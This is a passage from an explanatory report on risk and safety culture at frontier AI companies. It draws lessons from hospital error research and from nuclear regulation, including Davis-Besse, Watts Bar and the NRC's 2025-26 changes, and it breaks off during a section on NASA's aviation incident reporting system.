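# Risk culture in AI companies: leadership signals, speaking up, and what outsiders can observe

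## What risk culture is and why it is hard to see from outside

Risk culture is the shared norms and habits that shape how people in an organisation notice, discuss and act on risk. People in nuclear power and aviation call it safety culture, a term that came into use after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. Companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day) now face the same question as those industries, which is whether staff treat danger in practice the way the company has promised in writing.

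A company's safety practices can differ from its promises when a launch is near. In 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, promised the White House that it would test new models rigorously for dangers such as help with building bioweapons, and it later wrote a testing protocol for catastrophic risks. In spring 2024 its testers fit the evaluations of a new model, GPT-4o, into one week to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders, according to a Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal. The company had invited employees to a launch party before testing began. OpenAI denied cutting corners. A member of the testing team said a week was enough to finish the work, but conceded that the timing had been "squeezed" and that the team did not want to repeat it. Both accounts may well be accurate. The team completed the protocol, and the staff who watched learned how much time testing would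 get when a launch date was near, which nobody could have learned from the protocol itself.

### The main terms

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk culture at AI developers as the "norms, attitudes and behaviors related to awareness, management and controls of risks", a definition it takes from the European Central Bank. It includes culture because, although senior managers make the large decisions, people several levels below them create and observe much of the risk. For example, an engineer usually decides whether to report an odd test result.

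Safety climate is the part of culture that a questionnaire can measure, namely what staff say about how their workplace treats safety at a given time.

Tone from the top, which bank supervisors use as an indicator of risk culture, means what senior leaders signal about risk through words, decisions, budgets and promotions. Campos and colleagues define it mainly as communication and hold that it ultimately drives every other aspect of culture. The wider definition is more useful to an outsider because leaders give up less by talking about safety than by acting on it. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that his company made significant efforts to build safety in "at all levels". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) recalled the remark in August, when experts were questioning the practices of OpenAI and its rival Anthropic after a run of security incidents.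 The same article reported that OpenAI was delaying a new model, Astra, for fear of what hackers could do with it. The delay is better evidence of tone from the top than Altman's statement because delaying a model costs money, even if OpenAI also had other reasons for it.

In a speak-up culture, people raise concerns without fear of punishment and expect someone to act on them. The expectation of action is easy to overlook. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, a few engineers warned repeatedly that launching in the cold raised the risk of failure, but pressure at NASA and its contractor kept their warnings from stopping the launch.

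Just culture is a rule developed in aviation that lets staff report honest mistakes without punishment but still sanctions recklessness. Campos and colleagues describe it only as the absence of retaliation for reporting, which leaves out the sanctions. Without sanctions, a reckless employee could escape any consequence by filing a report.

### Three layers of culture

The organisational psychologist Edgar Schein's account of culture best explains why it is hard to see from outside. *Coming to a New Awareness of Organizational Culture* (Schein, 1984, MIT Sloan Management Review) defines culture as a pattern of basic assumptions that a group has developed while coping with its problems, and that has worked well enough for the group to teach it to newcomers as the correct way to perceive, think and feel. *Organizational Culture and Leadership* (Schein, 2010) divides culture into three layers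 by how easily an observer can see them.

The surface level of culture in Schein's model consists of artefacts, such as offices, dress, rituals, organisation charts and everyday behaviour. Schein also counts published lists of values as artefacts, along with climate, which he regards as a product of culture and so not a substitute for it. The middle level consists of the beliefs and values that members state when asked. The deepest level consists of assumptions that members no longer notice and would find strange to debate.

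Schein warns that artefacts are easy to observe and very hard to decipher. The Egyptians and the Maya both built pyramids as tombs, for example, but the Maya also used theirs as temples. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a study of what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters, gives a corporate example. Meta's chief operating officer named her personal conference room "Only Good News", which Kroll and colleagues take as a sign that product problems ranked below growth. A visitor who knew only the name could not rule out a joke. Kroll and colleagues may still be right, and they have other evidence, including testimony by the former employee Frances Haugen that the company ignored internal research on teenagers' mental health.

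Stated values have a different weakness: they may be only aspirations. Hewlett-Packard was known for "The HP Way", a creed of consensus and teamwork, but engineers in its computer division found that they had to be competitive and political to get ahead.

Schein also describes how a value turns into an assumption. A leader proposes something, and at first it is only what the leader wants. The group acts on it and it succeeds. After enough successes, people forget it was ever a proposal. Bad habits can form the same way. If a team rushes its tests and the launch goes smoothly, the team may conclude that rushed tests are sufficient. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that something like this had happened at NASA before the Challenger launch. She called it the "normalization of deviance", in which people come to accept a degraded state as normal because nothing visible has gone wrong yet.

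Schein holds that an observer must live in the group for a long time or question insiders closely to reach the bottom layer. Most outsiders can do neither, so they work from documents. For instance, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores each company's safety framework, which is its published policy on assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. The paper gives Elon Musk's xAI 75% for speak-up culture, citing passages that promise anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation. That is a fair score for a document, but it covers only the upper two layers.

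In surgery, researchers have studied safety practice from the inside. Hospitals in Colorado reported that safety checklists were routine in their operating theatres, but a statewide survey suggested that surgical teams used them inconsistently. To check, Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015) arranged for trained team members at ten hospitals to record what happened in 854 cases. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* reports that teams did not fully comply with the checklists.

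### Why better teams reported more errors

Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that its members can ask questions, raise concerns and admit mistakes without suffering for it. The idea owes much to Amy Edmondson's 1996 study of hospital drug errors, whose result was the opposite of what she had expected.

According to Psych Safety's summary of her paper *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson studied eight units in two urban teaching hospitals. Over six months, medical investigators looked for drug errors through daily chart reviews, informal visits and confidential written reports. Separately, 159 of 289 nurses, physicians and pharmacists returned a survey about their unit and its nurse manager. Edmondson expected well-led units to have fewer errors, but more were detected in them. Detected errors ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days, and their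 rate had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the quality of the nurse manager's coaching and 0.76 with how well members thought their unit performed.

The pattern remained after adjusting for severity of illness, so sicker patients in the better units could not fully explain it. Edmondson came to think that perhaps the better teams made no more mistakes but were more willing to talk about them. She gave this explanation at a medical conference in 2019, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC). A second researcher, who had seen neither the survey nor the error data, had observed and interviewed staff in each of the eight units and ranked the units by openness. His ranking closely matched the error rates, with one unit out of place. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial".

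The most telling evidence is in a note to the paper. Good coaching was associated mainly with the number of errors that came to light only because somebody volunteered them, where the correlation was 0.79. For errors that investigators also found by reading charts, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant.

Eight units is a small sample, and the result for the survey's own measure of willingness to report was not statistically significant. Edmondson wrote that actual and detected errors are "confounded inextricably", and she only speculated that open units make fewer actual errors. In Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, she described the effect as a characteristic of small work groups, typically of four to 20 people, and said it was not an effect of organisational culture, because wards in the same hospital differed. A company with thousands of staff will therefore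 contain many climates, and an account from one team, good or bad, is mainly evidence about that team.

### The reporting problem as a formula

Edmondson treated detected errors as depending on at least two things, the errors people make and their willingness to report them. In its simplest form the relation is a product:

reports received = problems that exist × share that staff report

Take two invented firms.

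| | Problems that exist | Share that staff report | Reports received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| Firm B | 150 | 20% | 30 |

Suppose firm A has 100 problems and its staff report 60% of them, while firm B has 150 problems and its less frank staff report only 20%. Firm A would have 60 reports and firm B would have 30, so an outsider who ranked the firms by report count would put them in the wrong order. Firm B would look better than firm A whenever its staff reported less than 40% of their problems, the share at which both firms would have 60 reports.

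Trends mislead for the same reason. Suppose firm A cuts its problems to 90 and persuades staff to report 80% of them. Its count rises from 60 to 72, even though it has fewer problems and staff report a larger share of them. Suppose firm B dismisses someone for complaining and its reporting share drops to 10%. Its count halves to 15, so its annual report appears to show an improvement.

The number of reports depends on both how many problems exist and what share of them staff report, so estimating either one takes a second, independent count. If an auditor at firm A finds 20 problems by going through records, and staff had already reported 12 of them, the reporting share is about 60%. Firm A's 60 reports then imply a true total of about 100 problems (60 ÷ 0.6). Biologists estimate fish populations by the same method. The estimated total is too low when staff hide the same problems from the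 auditor as from their managers. The method also requires an auditor with access to the records, which the public does not have.

Senior leaders face a milder version of the same difficulty. Campos and colleagues point out that managers at each level have an incentive to pass good news upward and hold back the bad, so senior leaders may receive only a small fraction of the information they need. If two layers of management at firm A each pass on half of what they hear, only 15 of the 60 reports reach the top, and a chief executive who sincerely cares about safety can still be badly informed about it.

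### Four tests for a signal

A signal is something an outsider can see and use as evidence of a culture that cannot be seen directly. Its worth depends on four questions:

1. Can people outside the company see it?
2. Is it costly to fake?
3. Is its direction clear, so that more of it always means better, or always worse?
4. Has anyone shown that it goes with safety outcomes?

Outsiders can easily see a company's published policies, but these are weak evidence of its culture because a company with a bad culture can publish the same document as easily as a company with a good one. In interviews reported in *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (2022), a consultant complained that some organisations carry out hazard analysis, the systematic search for ways a product could do harm, mainly to placate newer recruits. Kroll and colleagues call the general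 pattern symbolic compliance, in which an organisation adopts the appearance of safety without changing its practices.

They describe a signal that is harder to fake, which comes from site reliability engineering, the discipline that keeps large online services running. Its central device is the error budget, the amount of failure that leaders agree in advance a service may have. When a team has used up that amount, it holds back new features. Executives can usually override the rule, but the process is deliberately burdensome and includes a written post-mortem. A firm that keeps to such a rule gives up launches, which a firm that only wanted to look careful would be reluctant to do. But most of this happens inside the company, and the signals outsiders can see are often easier to fake.

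A higher number of reports can be a sign of either a better or a worse risk culture, as firms A and B show. Public resignations are also hard to interpret, since they may point to a bad culture or to one where people feel able to say why they are leaving.

Few signals have been shown to correlate with safety outcomes. Kroll and colleagues note that research on psychological safety and diverse teams has more often measured productivity and profit than safety. They add that people widely assume the documentation AI companies produce about their models and data reduces risk, but whether it does is an empirical question.

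Kroll and colleagues give a warning that applies to any checklist of signals, including this one. Under the heading "Culture is not an operating system", they draw on the sociologist Susan Silbey to object to engineers who treat culture as something to install. They argue that a culture determines which safety actions people regard as possible and legitimate, but does not carry out those actions. A junior pilot may feel entitled to overrule a captain, but whether the override holds depends on whether the airline has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a catastrophe. An appointed critic is the clearest example of a safety practice that fails on its own. Experiments with devil's advocates have found limited effects when the rest of the team regards the dissent as a procedure, and a critic without independence, information or influence may add only the appearance of scrutiny.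 Kroll and colleagues still say that some practices, such as certain kinds of team training, can improve safety substantially. But an outsider cannot measure a company's culture by checking whether it has a hotline, an annual staff survey and a safety committee.

### What is different about AI companies

Growth is one difference. If culture is what a group teaches its newcomers, a company that hires very quickly has many learners and few teachers. Schein adds that people bring assumptions from earlier groups. Departures complicate matters further. After several people left OpenAI's safety and policy teams in 2024, Fortune (2024) noted that many dozens of employees still worked on AI safety. It was an open question whether they shared their former colleagues' concerns.

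Staff at these companies also commonly receive part of their pay as equity. An engineer whose savings depend on the next valuation has a financial reason to hope that a worrying result is a false alarm, and to keep quiet about it outside the company. Nobody has measured well how strong this effect is, and equity could have the opposite effect on someone who expects a disaster to destroy the company's value.

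Secrecy makes risk culture hard to see from outside. Companies seldom publish how many internal concerns they receive. In *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights quoted a 2024 New York Times report in which OpenAI insiders complained of "a culture of recklessness and secrecy". Some of the secrecy is commercial, and Kroll and colleagues observe that trade secrets can cover safety practices themselves.

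Competition affects risk culture in two ways. Kroll and colleagues list talk of an "AI race" and rapid product cycles as signs of a permanent rush culture, in which late projects make up time by cutting into the safety margin. They also point out that leading researchers can choose their employer, and do move when they think a company isn't serious about safety. This gives companies an incentive to take safety seriously, but an equal incentive to appear to, because recruits, like everyone else outside, must judge largely by what they can see.

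Finally, AI companies have few past accidents to learn from, which is mostly a problem for studying safety outcomes. Edmondson could rank eight hospital units because drug errors were frequent and investigators shared a definition of them. Researchers have no comparable data on severe harm from frontier models. Kroll and colleagues argue that AI developers can learn from other industries without waiting for disasters of their own, because rushed work, suppressed bad news and misplaced confidence in low failure estimates preceded disasters in many of them. This is a good reason to look for the same warning signs in AI companies, but it doesn't show how strongly any one sign predicts harm there. To find that out, researchers will have to rely mostly on near misses, which are more common than disasters but become public mainly when a company chooses to disclose them.

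## Nuclear power: inspecting and surveying safety culture

Nuclear regulators have tried to judge safety culture for about forty years. In the United States, they keep inspectors at every plant, and researchers have compared staff surveys with operating records across almost the whole industry. AI has nothing like this yet, so the American record is useful for judging how much inspectors and surveys can reveal.

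### From Chernobyl to a definition

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a group of experts advising the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 summary report on the causes of that year's Chernobyl accident. It used the term again in a 1988 set of safety principles. Its fourth report, *Safety Culture* (1991), known as INSAG-4, defined safety culture as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensure that "nuclear plant safety issues receive the attention warranted by their significance". INSAG-4 also describes what this requires of policy, managers and individual staff, and what tangible evidence an assessor might look for.

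The mention of organisations matters because early accounts of Chernobyl mostly blamed the operators. According to Aerossurance's *Chernobyl*, a safety consultancy's summary of later analysis, the operators did put the reactor into a dangerously unstable state, but they broke no vital operating policies because none existed. Nobody had told the plant's management how much the plant's safety depended on one particular operating limit, either.

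INSAG-4's definition is hard to apply because only someone who already knows how significant a problem is can judge whether it gets the attention it deserves. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, both the operator and the regulator misjudged a problem's significance.

### Davis-Besse

The lid of a reactor vessel, called the head, is made of thick carbon steel with a thin stainless steel lining. Metal tubes called nozzles pass through it so that control rods can move in and out. The cooling water inside contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. If a nozzle cracks, water can seep out and leave acid on top of the head, where it can corrode the carbon steel.

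The Davis-Besse reactor shut down for refuelling on 16 February 2002. Its operator, FirstEnergy, found cracks in three nozzles near the centre of the reactor vessel head and reported them on 27 February, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Cracked nozzles lead to corrosion*. Workers then removed one nozzle and cleared away the boric acid around it to look for the cause. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the country's reactors, reports in its *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014) that the acid had eaten through the carbon steel, leaving only the thin stainless lining to hold the reactor's full operating pressure.

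*Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, an NRC brochure, recounts that the industry considered this kind of corrosion in 1993 and thought it unlikely, because someone would detect a leak before it did serious damage. The NRC agreed. This reasoning assumed that staff would recognise the signs of a leak and act on them. One sign at Davis-Besse was rust that clogged air filters inside the reactor building, and staff responded by changing the filters more often. GAO (2004), a report by congressional auditors, reproduces a picture of rust and boric acid on the reactor vessel head. The plant had shown this picture to the NRC's inspector during the refuelling outage of 2000.

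Production pressure affected when Davis-Besse shut down. In late 2001, NRC staff were worried about cracks at similar plants and drafted an order to shut the plant for an inspection. According to NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, FirstEnergy resisted and claimed it could run the plant safely until its planned outage at the end of March 2002. The NRC shelved the order, and the plant ran until 16 February. FirstEnergy later reviewed its own management and blamed a focus on production, combined with doing the minimum that regulations required. In 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million to defer prosecution, and accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC while arguing for the delay.

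The plant's official standing reflected none of this. GAO found that the NRC inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions about its condition because it regarded FirstEnergy as a good performer. This made the NRC less likely to find problems that would lower the rating. An NRC task force concluded that the damage was preventable. According to *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, the task force found that the owner had not ensured that safety issues got enough attention, and that the NRC had not used information it already had when assessing the plant.

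An outsider who relied on the ratings in 2001 would have counted Davis-Besse among the well-run plants. The problem became known when workers physically examined the metal, which they did at that time because cracks at other plants had alarmed the regulator. Auditors and prosecutors then established over several years what people at the plant had known.

### How the NRC records culture

The NRC published two policy statements about safety culture at nuclear plants, the first in 1989. One covered conduct in control rooms, and the other asked plants to maintain a "safety conscious work environment", in which workers can raise safety concerns without fear of retaliation. After Davis-Besse, the NRC also changed the Reactor Oversight Process, its system for inspecting and rating plants. NRC's *Safety Culture and Nuclear Reactors* dates the present form of the agency's culture oversight to that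 change, made in 2006.

That system starts with resident inspectors. The NRC stations at least two at each site to watch daily work, and some people now propose that outside evaluators do the same inside AI companies. When an inspector finds that a plant has done something wrong, they first decide whether the problem is more than minor. If it is, the NRC gives the finding a colour for its importance to safety: green for very low, white for low to moderate, yellow for substantial and red for high.

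The inspector may then add a label for the habit that contributed most to the problem. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) gives the example of a worker who does maintenance without an approved work order. The inspector can record that single lapse and also label it as a sign of weak work control across the plant. Until 2026 there were 23 such labels, called cross-cutting aspects, in three areas: human performance, the finding and fixing of problems, and the safety conscious work environment.

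Repeated labels are meant to show what a plant's safety culture is like. Originally, four findings with the same label within twelve months made a "theme", and the NRC could declare a "cross-cutting issue" if it was also concerned about the plant's response. In 2015 the NRC raised the number to six and required the theme to last for three assessment periods in a row. *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (Gavrilas, 2025) reports that the NRC declared only two cross-cutting issues in about ten years under the new rules, and that the same findings would have produced 89 themes under the old threshold, although half of those lasted for just one assessment period.

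The NRC also uses the colours to decide how closely to watch a plant. Most plants are in the first column of a five-column table called the action matrix. A plant that reaches the third column gets a larger inspection, in which NRC staff judge for themselves whether the plant's culture contributed to its problems.

The NRC set out its expectations for safety culture in another policy statement in June 2011. David Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer then at the Union of Concerned Scientists, complained in *NRC and Safety Culture* (2014) that the statement encourages plant owners to have a positive safety culture but does not require it. He thought this made it close to worthless. He had a point about enforcement, but inspectors could still use the labels to raise the subject with a plant's managers.

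Workers can also go directly to the NRC with an "allegation", an unverified claim of wrongdoing or danger. An allegation is a complaint for the regulator to evaluate, unlike the confidential incident reports used in aviation. The NRC counts allegations by site, and in 2010 those from plant staff ranged from 1 to 66 per site, with an average of about 6.

Edmondson found that more open hospital teams reported more errors, but more allegations to the nuclear regulator may indicate less openness within a plant. Morrow and colleagues suggest that a sharp rise in allegations may mean staff have lost confidence in how the plant handles problems, or no longer feel safe raising them internally. Workers who trust their supervisors have less reason to go to the regulator. A low count is ambiguous, though, because staff may also be too afraid to report to anyone.

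### Watts Bar

A chilling-effect letter is the NRC's formal notice that workers at a plant appear afraid to raise concerns. The NRC sent one on 23 March 2016 to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company, about its Watts Bar plant.

The evidence came from employees. The NRC had begun a review in late 2015 after learning of problems through inspections and allegations. On 4 January 2016, TVA's inspector general, an internal watchdog, received a complaint of a "chilled/hostile" environment in the operations department and passed what it learned to the NRC, according to the inspector general's *Request for Final Action* (2017). NRC staff also interviewed employees.

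The letter, quoted in Occupational Health & Safety's *NRC Sets Nov. 2 Meeting on Watts Bar Work Environment* (2017), reported "a perception that operators are not free to raise safety concerns" without fear of retaliation. In its press release, NRC (2016) added that people outside the control room may have unduly influenced some licensed operators. The NRC had found no serious safety violations, so a rating based only on violations could have missed the problem. The regulator acted on what staff said about their workplace, before anything had gone badly wrong.

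The NRC asked TVA for a plan within 30 days and noted that an earlier order on the same subject, covering all three of TVA's nuclear stations, was still in force. TVA replied on time. According to Electricity Forum's *TVA will outline changes made to limit chilling environment*, a TVA vice president acknowledged that some workers may have felt intimidated, or felt that production came before safety, while the company was preparing to start the plant's second reactor.

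TVA took much longer to repair the plant's safety culture than to reply to the letter. In April 2017 its inspector general published a consultant's review of how the company had evaluated the problem. Lochbaum (2017), in *Watts Bar Lacks a Proper Safety Culture*, read the review as evidence that the plant had not restored a proper culture nearly 13 months after the letter. TVA and the NRC went to mediation that June, and a new order followed with a long list of corrective actions. The two were still meeting to discuss progress in October 2018 (Southeast Compact Commission, *Public Meeting Held re Safety Concerns at Watts Bar Nuclear Power Plant*).

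Outsiders were better served at Watts Bar than at Davis-Besse. The public learned of the problem within about three months of the inspector general receiving the complaint, and could read both the letter and TVA's answer. But this depended on employees willing to speak to someone other than their managers, and on a regulator with the power to demand a reply. The earlier order shows that TVA had already promised to fix such problems.

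### A survey of 63 sites

Letters and inspections cover one plant at a time. To find out whether safety culture is correlated with performance across the industry, Morrow and colleagues used a summer 2010 survey by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the US industry set up to monitor itself. The institute invited 6,333 randomly chosen workers and received usable answers from 2,876, who worked at 63 sites, or 97% of the country's operating plants.

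Workers rated statements on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The researchers cut 110 statements to 60 and found that the answers fell into nine groups, or factors:

- management commitment to safety
- willingness to raise concerns
- decision-making
- supervisors' responsibility for safety
- questioning attitude
- communication about safety
- personal responsibility for safety
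- priority given to safety
- quality of training

They then compared each site's average score with eleven measures of performance in 2010 and again in 2011. A negative correlation means plants with better survey scores had fewer problems.

| Performance measure | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Allegations to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Findings with any culture label | −0.39* | −0.20 |
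| Findings labelled human performance | −0.28* | −0.12 |
| Findings labelled finding and fixing problems | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Cross-cutting issues | −0.23 | −0.26* |
| Level of NRC oversight | −0.23 | −0.30* |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Human error rate | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Power lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Worker accident rate | 0.01 | −0.25 |

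\* Statistically significant at the 5% level.

Thirteen of the 22 correlations are significant, when chance alone would produce about one. The measures overlap, so the thirteen results are not independent, but the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. The relationships are modest. At a correlation of −0.37, someone comparing two plants by survey score alone would pick the one with fewer unplanned shutdowns roughly 62% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

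The evidence that the survey predicted 2011 results is weaker than the table suggests. When the researchers put all nine factors into one statistical model, it explained 48% of the variation in the next year's allegations and 27% of the variation in chemistry. With nine factors and only 63 sites, some of that fit would be expected by chance. After the standard adjustment for this, the figures drop to 39% and 15%, and for the NRC's other six measures they are 6% or less. The models also did not account for each plant's record in 2010. A plant with trouble in one year often has trouble in the next, so a survey taken during a bad year could appear to predict problems that everyone on site already knew about.

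Questioning attitude, which covers things like whether staff promptly report conditions that could affect safety, had the steadiest link with allegations (−0.41 in 2010 and −0.48 in 2011). The researchers learned very little from the questions about personal responsibility. Nearly everyone agreed strongly with statements such as "it is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns", and the average score was 6.54 out of 7. People rate themselves more generously than their workplace, so an employer could get a flattering result by asking staff about themselves.

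The survey also bears on Edmondson's finding that climate differed between wards of the same hospital. Plants differed by more than chance, but the published statistics imply that only about 6% of the variation in individual scores was between plants, and the rest was between people at the same plant. The calculation is (3.71 − 1) ÷ (3.71 + 45) ≈ 0.056, where 3.71 is the paper's ratio of between-plant to within-plant variation and 45 is one less than the average number of respondents per site. Averaging 46 answers gives a fairly stable score for a site, with a reliability of about 0.73 (1 is perfect), but averaging five randomly chosen answers would give a reliability of about 0.23. Anyone who judges a company by a few employees' accounts has the same problem, and those employees are seldom a random sample.

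### Do good answers come before fewer accidents?

The nuclear survey couldn't test whether culture prevents severe accidents, because there were none to count. Studies in other industries have used injuries and accidents instead. Morrow and colleagues summarise three meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. Michael Christian and colleagues (2009) found an average correlation of −0.39 between an organisation's safety climate and bad safety outcomes across six studies, and Jeremy Beus and colleagues (2010) found −0.24 with injury rates across eleven. On these figures, climate would account for about 6% to 15% of the differences in outcomes. Correlations with safe behaviour are higher, from 0.43 to 0.61, but the same employees usually reported both the climate and their own behaviour, which tends to inflate the correlation.

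An accident can also change survey answers. Someone who has just seen a colleague hurt may rate the managers lower, or managers may respond with a safety campaign that raises the ratings. Researchers try to separate cause from effect by checking whether the accidents came before or after the survey. Sharon Clarke's 2006 meta-analysis found an average correlation between ratings and accidents of 0.22 (ignoring the sign) in 25 studies that looked back at earlier accidents, and 0.35 in six studies that followed workers afterwards. One would expect the opposite if accidents were simply lowering the ratings. But six studies are few, and Beus and colleagues found that injuries predicted an organisation's safety climate better than its climate predicted injuries.

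Safety climate and accidents most likely influence each other. Andrew Neal and Mark Griffin followed work groups for five years and found that climate affected motivation, motivation affected behaviour, and behaviour predicted accidents in the following year. Climate did not predict the accident rate directly. A survey taken before an incident is therefore better evidence than one taken afterwards, when the answers may partly reflect the incident.

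### The dispute over measurement

Some safety researchers doubt that questionnaires measure culture. Frank Guldenmund, a Dutch specialist, has argued that they measure attitudes, mostly towards management, and not the deeper assumptions in Schein's model. Respondents also tend to report the values that their organisation professes. The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins thinks surveys describe culture in too little detail to explain why people act as they do. He prefers long observation or the detailed testimony that public inquiries collect after accidents. He has also argued that culture results from an organisation's structure, for example from whether safety specialists report to someone with the power to stop work.

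A review that the NRC itself published in 2002, the year of the Davis-Besse discovery, found that it was unclear what regulators could do to foster a strong safety culture and that researchers still had to identify reliable indicators of one. There is still no agreed definition or model of safety culture, according to *What is safety culture?*, a guide from RSSB, Britain's rail safety body.

Morrow and colleagues concede much of this. They say that a survey is only one indicator, that nobody has established a score that separates healthy cultures from unhealthy ones, and that plants with quite different cultures may be equally safe. But they reply that survey scores still correlated with reactor shutdowns and chemical impurities, which are not matters of opinion, and that this would not be expected if questionnaires recorded only professed values.

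That is good evidence against the claim that surveys are empty, but it doesn't answer Guldenmund's point about depth. A questionnaire can yield useful information about a plant without revealing its underlying assumptions. Hopkins's point about single organisations is stronger. A correlation of −0.37 across 63 sites is far too weak to judge any one of them by, and it took interviews and complaints to establish what was wrong at Watts Bar.

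The survey also supports Hopkins's warning that a low injury rate is a poor indicator of the risk of a major accident. Of the eleven measures, only the worker accident rate had no significant correlation with the overall culture score in either year.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In 2024 Congress told the NRC to make its inspections more efficient and specifically to assess the cross-cutting programme. An executive order in May 2025 then directed the agency to reduce unnecessary burdens on plants. NRC staff considered abolishing the culture labels. Gavrilas advised against this because the programme was the only part of the Reactor Oversight Process that tracked safety culture. She also cited an internal review which found that plants with a theme were at least twice as likely as others to show declining performance within the next year. Part of that link may be mechanical, since a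 plant with many findings can more easily receive both a theme and a worse rating, but few indicators of culture have this kind of evidence.

She recommended a simpler scheme instead, in which inspectors would label findings by the three broad areas and drop the 23 aspects. The commissioners disagreed about how objectively anyone could measure culture. Wright (2025), in *Notation Vote Response Sheet*, called the programme too subjective and asked staff to look for objective methods. Nieh (2025), in *Commissioner Nieh's comments on SECY-25-0045*, cautioned against such a search because the NRC had few experts in behavioural science and, in his view, had no need to look unless there were signs of trouble. He trusted the resident inspectors and the industry's own monitoring to notice a decline. At Davis-Besse, though, the people on site did not recognise the signs of trouble. Crowell, in *Commissioner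 Crowell's Comments on SECY-25-0045*, opposed the simpler labels and valued the programme for its early indications of decline.

The commission adopted the three broad labels in January 2026. It also told staff to reconsider how many findings should make a theme, or to propose another objective test (Safford 2026, *Staff Requirements*). The same decision changed the action matrix, which may matter as much. A plant no longer moves into the third column by accumulating several white findings, so fewer plants may receive the inspection in which the NRC itself assesses their safety culture. But no plant had reached the third column that way since 2015, and the NRC can still order a separate inspection of the work environment.

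Larger cuts followed. On 25 March 2026 the commission voted for changes that, combined with other measures, reduce routine inspection hours by 38%, according to NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). At a typical site, hours fall from 2,018 to 1,245 a year, according to King's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026). The two resident inspectors stay. Every two years, a team used to inspect how well a plant found and fixed its problems. That inspection is no longer routine, and its content moves into the residents' yearly checks. Residents will also monitor the safety conscious work environment through their daily checks or a deeper annual one.

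The staff had reasons for this. Events that could have led to an accident had fallen by about 60% in 25 years, and none of the twelve white findings the NRC made under that procedure in the past decade came from the team inspection held every two years. But some of this evidence is the NRC's own findings, which depend partly on how hard inspectors look. In 2025, 90 of the country's 95 reactors were in the top category, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*, but Davis-Besse also had a good rating before its problems were discovered.

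The rules on what inspectors report have also changed. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) explains that, under screening guidance in force since 18 May 2026, not every deficiency will become a reported finding. King says a deficiency must have some actual impact to be reported, so a problem that might only threaten reliability later counts as minor. Plants must still correct minor problems, but outsiders will see fewer of them in public reports, and inspectors will have fewer findings to label. The staff acknowledged that this could affect the cross-cutting programme, and that less inspection could delay spotting early signs of decline. They also recommended fewer hours for checking boric acid corrosion, which nearly breached the reactor vessel at Davis-Besse. The NRC aims to finish reviewing the new system's effects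 by December 2028.

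## Aviation: Boeing and confidential reporting

American aviation relies heavily on people reporting their own mistakes. Since 1976, pilots, mechanics and others have sent more than two million incident reports to NASA's confidential reporting system, under rules that protect honest mistakes but not recklessness. Boeing also gave its staff a confidential channel, but employees told outside experts that they did not trust it.

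### How NASA's system works

In October 1974 a United Airlines flight had an incident that foreshadowed the crash of TWA flight 514 that December. United told its own pilots, but nobody had a way to warn pilots at other airlines, according to *CALLBACK*, the newsletter of NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting programme in May 1975. It then asked NASA to take over because it recognised that people would be reluctant to trust an agency that could punish them (*NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from the pilots' association AOPA). NASA's system began work in April 1976. The FAA helps pay for it, but NASA receives the reports and has no role in enforcement.

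Anyone involved in flying can file a report. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days, and the analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. If a report describes a hazard, they can send an alert, without names, to whoever has the authority to fix it. They may also telephone the reporter to clear up details. The reporter's name and address are on the ID strip at the top of the form, which NASA returns to the reporter as proof of filing. NASA then deletes the identifying data from its own files and destroys the original report.

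The proof matters because of the limited immunity that comes with it. Suppose a pilot strays from an assigned altitude by mistake and the FAA finds out. The FAA can still rule that the pilot broke a regulation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
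- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have noticed it.

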